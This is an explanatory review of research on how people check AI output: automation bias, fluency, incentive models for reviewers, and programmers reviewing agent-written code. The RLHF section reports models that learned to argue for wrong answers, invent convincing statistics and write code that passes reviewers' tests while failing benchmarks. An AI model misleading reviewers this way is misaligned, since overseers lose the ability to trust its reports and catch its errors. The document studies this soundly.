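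In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the AI overrode it. If we count each override as a judgement that the AI was wrong, we can estimate $d'$ (how well people told wrong answers from right ones) and $c$ (how much evidence they needed before rejecting an answer).

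| Group | Overrode wrong answers | Overrode right answers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Participants who received pay and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because they received pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

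Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning about it. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such answer as surrender.

This measure records only people's answers, not their reasoning. People without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones that come naturally to people. Some participants had probably made the same mistake themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The 73% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often people adopted a wrong answer without scrutiny.

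The evidence suggests that people deferred partly because they trusted the AI. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But reasoned trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because participants who learned after every problem whether they had been right still followed 58% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident wording makes people treat the AI as an authority, but their experiments cannot test this because they did not vary the wording. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause the behaviour.

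### Longer explanations and finished-looking documents

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that presentation matters. People overestimated how accurate LLM answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, wording that expressed uncertainty helped people judge the answers better.

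Length differs from fluency, since a long explanation can be harder to read than a short one. People may instead take length as a sign of knowledge, as they reasonably might with a colleague, who would struggle to write a page on something he knew nothing about. This inference works badly for LLMs, whose errors can sound fluent and convincing, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Steyvers and colleagues' finding is also about confidence, and people who feel more confident don't necessarily check less.

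Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index uses "fluency" to mean skill in using AI, not ease of reading, but it is relevant to whether people question work that looks finished. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, of which 1,209 produced an artifact such as a document or a program. In those 1,209 conversations, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They also checked facts less often.

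Users who made artifacts questioned the reasoning behind their documents and programs less, even though they were 9.7 percentage points more likely to keep refining the work over several exchanges. In the sample as a whole, conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely as others to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. The data therefore don't fit the simple explanation that these users took the first version and left.

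A finished look may discourage questions. But users may have checked the output outside the chat, and Anthropic also suggests that precision may matter less for some artifacts, such as a screen design. The index doesn't compare polished artifacts with rough ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of polish.

### Does harder reading make people think harder?

If easy reading suppresses doubt, making a text harder to read should lead people to question it more. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported an experiment with 40 people in which participants solved more problems of the bat-and-ball kind when the text was in a hard-to-read font. The result seemed to show that a small obstacle to reading makes people stop and analyse, which suggested a very easy way to make people check AI output.

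In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and the effect disappeared. People averaged 1.43 correct answers out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people of different ability or in different settings. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they spent the extra time on analysis.

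Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether hard-to-read fonts help only people who have the skills to benefit from a second look. They took participants' skill with numbers into account and added problems that needed no mathematics, but the hard-to-read font still made no difference.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the fluency account, in which any difficulty in reading prompts deliberate thought. They are less informative about AI prose because readers can see that an ugly font has nothing to do with whether a text is true, whereas a contradiction or a muddled argument is often a sign of error. Participants in the font experiments also solved problems themselves rather than judging someone else's answer. Fluent AI prose may escape scrutiny mainly because it lacks the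 flaws that people use to spot mistakes.

### Training models on human approval

Developers may unintentionally remove such warning signs when they train models to please people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the original model to score well on those predictions. If the people giving feedback miss an error, the training can reward the model for similar errors.

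Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to see in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each short program. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers caught far fewer of their errors afterwards.

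| Task | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

After RLHF, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, a model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the reviewer cited them as a reason to agree.

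Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward answers that sounded right but could not check whether they were correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model in the version with the general reward model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

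They did not repeat the human review or retrain the programming model, where the text of about a third of the problems had also been cut. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore best read as showing what can happen when training rewards persuasion, with little or no reward for accuracy. In a comparison that rewarded actual correctness, the model's errors misled people far less often.

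The reviewers' behaviour is informative whatever the flaws in the training, because they missed more errors after RLHF without any sign of trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the story questions before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The programs also became harder to read, and so less fluent. Reviewers who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, a program written by the model after RLHF passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test.

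## How do the cost and frequency of errors change how hard people check?

Skipping a check can be a reasonable decision. Checking takes time, and many AI outputs are correct or contain mistakes that do little harm. Whether a check is worth making depends on the probability $p$ that the output is wrong, the probability $d$ that the check finds the error if there is one, the loss $L$ that finding it avoids, and the cost $c$ of checking. A check saves something only if the output is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability $p \times d$. Its average benefit is therefore $p \times d \times L$, and it pays when

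$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an AI drafts an email to a colleague. The draft has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, which would cost $5 in confusion, and a careful reread would find 80% of mistakes. Rereading saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $5, or $0.20, on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes a dollar's worth of time. Now suppose an AI suggests a drug dose that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong dose would do $10,000 worth of harm. A check that finds 80% of errors saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000, or $80, on average, which is well worth $5 of a doctor's time. At these costs, rereading the email would be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of drafts contained a mistake, while checking the dose would be worthwhile if more than one in 1,600 were wrong.

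The same reasoning applies to how hard a person thinks during a check. If extra care raised the share of errors found from 80% to 95%, it would save another $15 per dose but less than four cents per email.

The rule leaves out false alarms. A doctor who wrongly rejects 5% of correct doses, at a cost of $100 each in delay, loses almost $5 per dose on average, which is much less than $80. But as an AI improves, there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to reject by mistake, so checking can eventually do more harm than good.

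Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Accepting is the better choice when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Here $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time, earns 6 cents per right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values the effort at 1 cent. The last term is 1/6, so the worker does best by accepting answers from any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. A perfectly informed and rational person may therefore defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are.

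People who weigh the cost and frequency of errors can still check too little for everyone else's good, because they act on the error rate they believe in and the losses they bear themselves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misjudgement of an AI's ability affects whether a better AI leads to better joint results. The problem of who bears the loss arises in any job where one person does the checking and someone else suffers from the mistakes.

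### Costs, stakes and accountability

If the rule describes real behaviour, people should check less when checking takes more work. The largest relevant experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant reviewed ten tables, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. All participants had to mark incorrect figures, and half also had to enter the right value.

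Participants who had to enter the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more of the errors. The paper's abstract presents this as a loss of engagement. But these participants also raised fewer false alarms and judged slightly more figures correctly (68% compared with 66%), although that difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for participants' characteristics. The pattern looks more like a higher threshold for marking a figure as incorrect than a loss of ability.

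The experiment also added work to rejecting a figure rather than to checking it. Someone could read the table carefully, mildly suspect an error and decide that it wasn't worth the typing. Others may have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct, which would explain the drop in false alarms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people report fewer errors when reporting takes more work, but weaker evidence that they look less carefully.

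Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. That isn't strong evidence against the rule, since the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person for ten tables. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for every correct answer did make them somewhat better at resisting bad advice.

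Participants may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise some errors, rather than the motivation to look for them. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers, but only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. In the rule, a bonus raises $L$ but may not raise $d$. If a reviewer has almost no chance of recognising an error, looking for it is a waste of effort even when the stakes are high.

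Accountability can give people more reason to avoid mistakes, even without payment, because they have to explain the mistakes they make. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with people who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This fits surveys in which people commonly say they check because a mistake would be embarrassing.

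Legal liability works in a similar way. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh use a theoretical model to ask whether the developers or the operators of an AI system should pay for the harm its errors cause. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. If monitoring costs an operator more than it saves, liability only changes who pays for the harm.

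### How often the AI is wrong

People should also check less when errors are less likely, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents per correct answer and could win a further $20 in a lottery that favoured those who were more accurate.

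Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement, and searched less, when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the odds at 50-50. This is what the rule predicts. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information.

The bigger problem was that participants overruled the AI too often. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the AI. Of the statements participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. So people can check less when an AI is confident and still rely on it too little.

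Agarwal and colleagues told participants how likely each answer was to be right. In other settings, people have to learn an AI's error rate from experience, and they may learn it slowly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

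Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 in the three groups. That is a drop of 20 cents, but actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about doing this well may explain some of the gap. Failures on simple diagrams also didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. Bids measure willingness to use an AI rather than effort in checking it, but people who barely change their beliefs about its error rate are unlikely to change their checking much either.

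Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones. They found no difference in how the two groups reviewed the next seven figures. However, participants who missed the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI.

The pattern of errors may matter as well as the average rate. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do simulated flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. Participants noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed failures well in either case. This also fits the rule, because checking the gauges takes attention away from any other work a person has to do.

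### The recruiters who "fell asleep"

The best-known experiment on AI quality and effort, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's verdict on a candidate or investigate, at a cost, and learn the truth for certain. The recruiter investigates only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the cost, which is the rule above with $d$ and $L$ both set to 1. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to less accurate decisions, because the recruiter may stop investigating.

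Suppose a check costs $0.40 and finds 80% of errors, and each error costs $10. Checking saves money only when more than 5% of outputs are wrong. If the AI is wrong 6% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and 1.2% of the final outputs are wrong. If the AI's error rate falls to 4%, the reviewer stops checking and 4% of the final outputs are wrong. However, the total cost per output, counting checks and remaining errors, falls from $0.52 to $0.40, so the more accurate AI is still the better choice as long as the same person bears both costs.

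To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and judge only whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew the candidates' true scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right in about 75%, about 85% or practically all cases, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 of the applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The estimates in the table cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

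| Recruiters' AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | – |
| "Bad" AI | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 75% |
| "Good" AI | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 85% |
| Perfect predictions | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | about 100% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 11 seconds longer per application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal sections of a candidate's CV. Recruiters with the 85% AI also spent about as long as those with no AI. The experiment therefore shows that recruiters spent less time with the better AI than with the worse one, but not that a good AI made them spend less time than they would have unaided.

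The difference in accuracy is even less certain, since the gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's ten-point accuracy scale, which took recruiters' confidence into account, the advantage of the worse AI was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

The economist Jason Collins (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, which is that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to about 74%. On these figures, they needed to defer more. Even the recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it so often that they were only 85% accurate. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage.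 One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have caused the difference in effort.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Psychologists have documented this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, because a vote corrects errors only when most voters are right. The students had no AI advice, so the result applies to reviewers of AI output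 only by analogy.

It is natural to put this down to laziness or failing attention, but signal detection theory offers another explanation: the best threshold rises as errors become rarer. When a missed error is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the best value of $c$ (the threshold's distance above the midpoint) is

$$\frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The table shows what this means for a reviewer with a $d'$ of 1.68, who catches 80% of errors when half the outputs are wrong.

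| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 32% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.02% |

The reviewer in the bottom row checks as hard as the one in the top row and is just as able to tell errors from correct output. He catches almost no errors because he treats a missed error as no worse than a false alarm. If a missed error were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 1% error rate would again catch 80% of errors.

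Epping and colleagues also tried to counteract the effect in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images came with feedback on the right answer. In the other images, 20% of the cells were cancerous throughout the experiment. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

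The mix of feedback images shifted people's thresholds, and it may have done so by changing their impression of how common cancerous cells were. The prizes could also explain the shift. Participants could win up to $30 for their performance on the feedback images alone, and calling a doubtful cell cancerous was more likely to be correct when half of those images were cancerous. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

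A manager whose reviewers miss rare errors needs to know why, because the remedies differ. If they have stopped looking, their review times should be short, and higher pay or more accountability should help. If they look carefully but demand too much evidence, they will raise very few false alarms, and they need a reason to treat misses as worse. If they can no longer see the errors, because their attention has faded or they have had too little practice, $d'$ should fall even among motivated reviewers who spend plenty of time. Higher pay would do little for them, just as it would not have helped the people in Beck and colleagues' experiment who did not understand the reporting rules.

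The available studies rarely separate these explanations. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent extra seconds when they worked with the worse AI, which suggests motivation, while the blood-cell results could mostly reflect a shift in threshold. Lapses of attention are a separate problem that bonuses would not fix, since Bainbridge described them in highly motivated operators.

### The contracting paradox

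Even when motivation is the whole problem, paying for it can become absurdly expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of their model. A worker reviews AI output and chooses an effort level $e$, which costs the worker $c(e)$ and finds an error with probability $q(e)$. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it, so its accuracy is

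$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

The employer cannot see how hard the worker tries and instead pays an amount $R$ for each correct output. A worker who does nothing still earns $R$ with probability $1-p$, and effort adds only $R \times p \times q(e)$ to the average payment. The worker will keep increasing effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

$$R \times p \times q'(e) = c'(e)$$

To keep effort the same when the AI's error rate halves, the employer must double the payment $R$. If the worker can only choose whether to check, $R$ must be at least $c/(p \times d)$.

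Suppose a check costs the worker $0.10 in effort and finds 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the employer must pay at least $0.10/(0.10 × 0.8), or $1.25, per correct output to make checking worthwhile for the worker. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum is $12.50. Almost every checked output is then correct, so the employer pays an average of about $12.48 per output for $0.10 of effort. That is worthwhile only if a mistake costs the employer more than about $1,560. If the employer could do the same check personally for $0.10, it would be worthwhile for any mistake that costs more than $12.50. When a mistake costs between $12.50 and about $1,560, the check is worth the effort but doesn't get done, because paying the worker enough to do it would cost the employer more than it saves.

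The paradox depends on the assumption that a worker's pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine the worker $12.50 for each wrong output, the incentive would be the same, and a worker who checked would lose only 2.5 cents per output on average. The threat of dismissal can work like a fine, so the problem may be milder in salaried jobs than in piecework. The model also assumes that workers care only about money and effort, but some of Beck and colleagues' participants wrote to say they were intrinsically motivated.

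Yin and colleagues prove that the payment needed to get workers to check an AI's output grows without limit as the AI improves, even with more complex reward schemes. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the average payment must grow at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. They also consider bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons between workers. For these schemes, the minimum they can prove grows much more slowly, in line with the logarithm of $1/p$ for a risk-neutral worker. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, this minimum doubles, while the minimum for proportional pay rises tenfold.

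According to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager might delay adopting a better AI, skip human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI to keep people engaged.

### Pay schemes that reward vigilance

Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer make the AI give wrong answers on a small share of tasks and pay a bonus each time the worker corrects one. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs, a worker who finds 80% of them needs a bonus of at least $0.10/(0.05 × 0.8), or $2.50, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The employer pays it on only 4% of outputs, so the average cost is 10 cents per output instead of $12.48. The saving is large because the employer pays this bonus only when a worker corrects a planted error, whereas it would pay a reward for accuracy mostly on outputs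 that the AI had already got right.

The calculation assumes that workers cannot recognise the planted errors. If they could, they would look only for those. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers slightly or reusing its past mistakes, which look more natural but are limited in number.

Holstein and colleagues tested a different scheme on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept it or solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for any image they solved themselves. The last group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for any image they solved themselves, but only if the AI's confidence was low.

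| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer directly. But many of those who got a bonus on every image entered the AI's answer themselves to collect the money, and some said so. People who got the targeted bonus had the highest accuracy but completed the fewest images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct images per person, compared with 16 without a bonus.

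The gain in accuracy may not be real either. The difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group would ordinarily give a t-value of about 0.5, a result consistent with chance. Holstein and colleagues instead report a highly significant t-value of 5.04 from a weighted test. The effect on whether people accepted the AI's answer is large enough that this doubt doesn't apply to it.

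Employers can also avoid paying people to check outputs that are almost certainly right. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know where to look for errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but 80% of its errors fall in a tenth of its outputs that it marks as uncertain. The error rate in that tenth is 8%, and the minimum payment in the earlier example falls from $12.50 to about $1.56 per correct output. The employer has to accept the remaining errors, which affect about one in 450 of the unchecked outputs.

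Agarwal and colleagues tried a version of this in a second experiment. They accepted the AI's verdict whenever it was confident and gave people only the rest, which raised overall accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. They then estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send a much smaller but substantial share of statements to people, but would be barely more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

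## How well do programmers check code written by AI?

Programmers can check AI output by running it, which few other workers can do. Code with a misspelt command usually won't start, and a program that divides by zero typically stops with an error message that identifies the faulty line. Programmers can also write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test may take a few minutes to write, but repeating it takes almost no effort. If people check more when checking is easy, programmers should check AI output more than most other workers do.

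Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Automated tools can miss these bugs because they rarely cause the failures that the tools detect. For example, a billing program that doesn't subtract refunds still runs smoothly and prints a total. To notice the mistake, someone has to know that refunds should lower the total and then try a case that includes a refund.

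### Bugs that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) tested whether people find bugs of this kind. Thirty-six people who knew Python, most of them intermediate programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI that edits the program itself. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third.

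Participants had to run automatic checks and could move on only when the code passed. Code with a silent defect passed, while code with a visible failure failed with a message explaining what was wrong. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. It was also little help in identifying risky tasks. Only one of 12 participants fixed a bug that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking, but average confidence on that task was 4.08.

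The paper distinguishes perceived oversight (feeling careful), behavioural oversight (visibly checking) and effective oversight (fixing the defect). This distinction is useful here because participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases.

| How participants dealt with a silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
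| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

So in 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task. One defect was the billing error above, in which the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily expose it. Even a sensible test, such as a cancelled charge, might miss it. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the error, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, making it the easiest of the six.

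Participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first, although they went beyond the required checks about as often (91% of cases, compared with 92%). They had just seen their first-round results, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure of 28% is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary work. Even that could be too high, because the agent's first attempt was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It could also be too low, because nobody was going to use the code, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

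Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on repairs, which only people who found a defect needed to make. Time spent not typing may be a better sign of thought. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, though part of that could have been waiting for the agent. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from failures.

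Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the research on complacency, though it would mean that a single success was enough to cause it.

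The comparison is too small to establish that. The 11 cases came from only six people. Each participant had the same order of tasks in both rounds, so the figures compare those six with 12 other people, and a couple of weak programmers among the six could account for much of the gap. If the six had fixed three more defects, their rate would have been 36%, close to the average for the whole experiment. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 in the main test). In a simpler comparison, participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

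### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied developers with much more reason to care about the code. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 people who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

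Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers seem to have checked the AI's work closely. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Their code also usually had to pass another developer's review before it went into the project.

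In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, including roughly 11 minutes of review and cleanup. The total time spent checking was higher, because the researchers recorded testing and debugging separately. Review and cleanup don't explain the slowdown by themselves, since the developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Becker and colleagues list unreliable AI output among five likely causes. The others include the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them, which left the AI less to contribute.

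The trial measured how long developers took, not how much thought they put in. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they used it. A task that takes longer but feels easier could well make people think they had saved time. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show how many mistakes the developers missed.

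The slowdown is out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, but METR thinks the real savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the tasks on which AI helps most were the most likely to be missing.

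METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because developers often turned to something unrelated while an agent worked and then found it hard to say how much time the task had taken them. This also makes checking harder to measure, because a review may now happen in short bursts between other jobs.

Self-reports are an unreliable measure of how much AI helps. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their own speed.

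### Asking the AI questions or leaving the work to it

The developers in METR's trials already knew their projects well. A programmer who uses AI while learning something new may never gain the knowledge needed to check the AI's code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. A random half could use a chat assistant that was able to write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

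The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill that matters most for catching faulty code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

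Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

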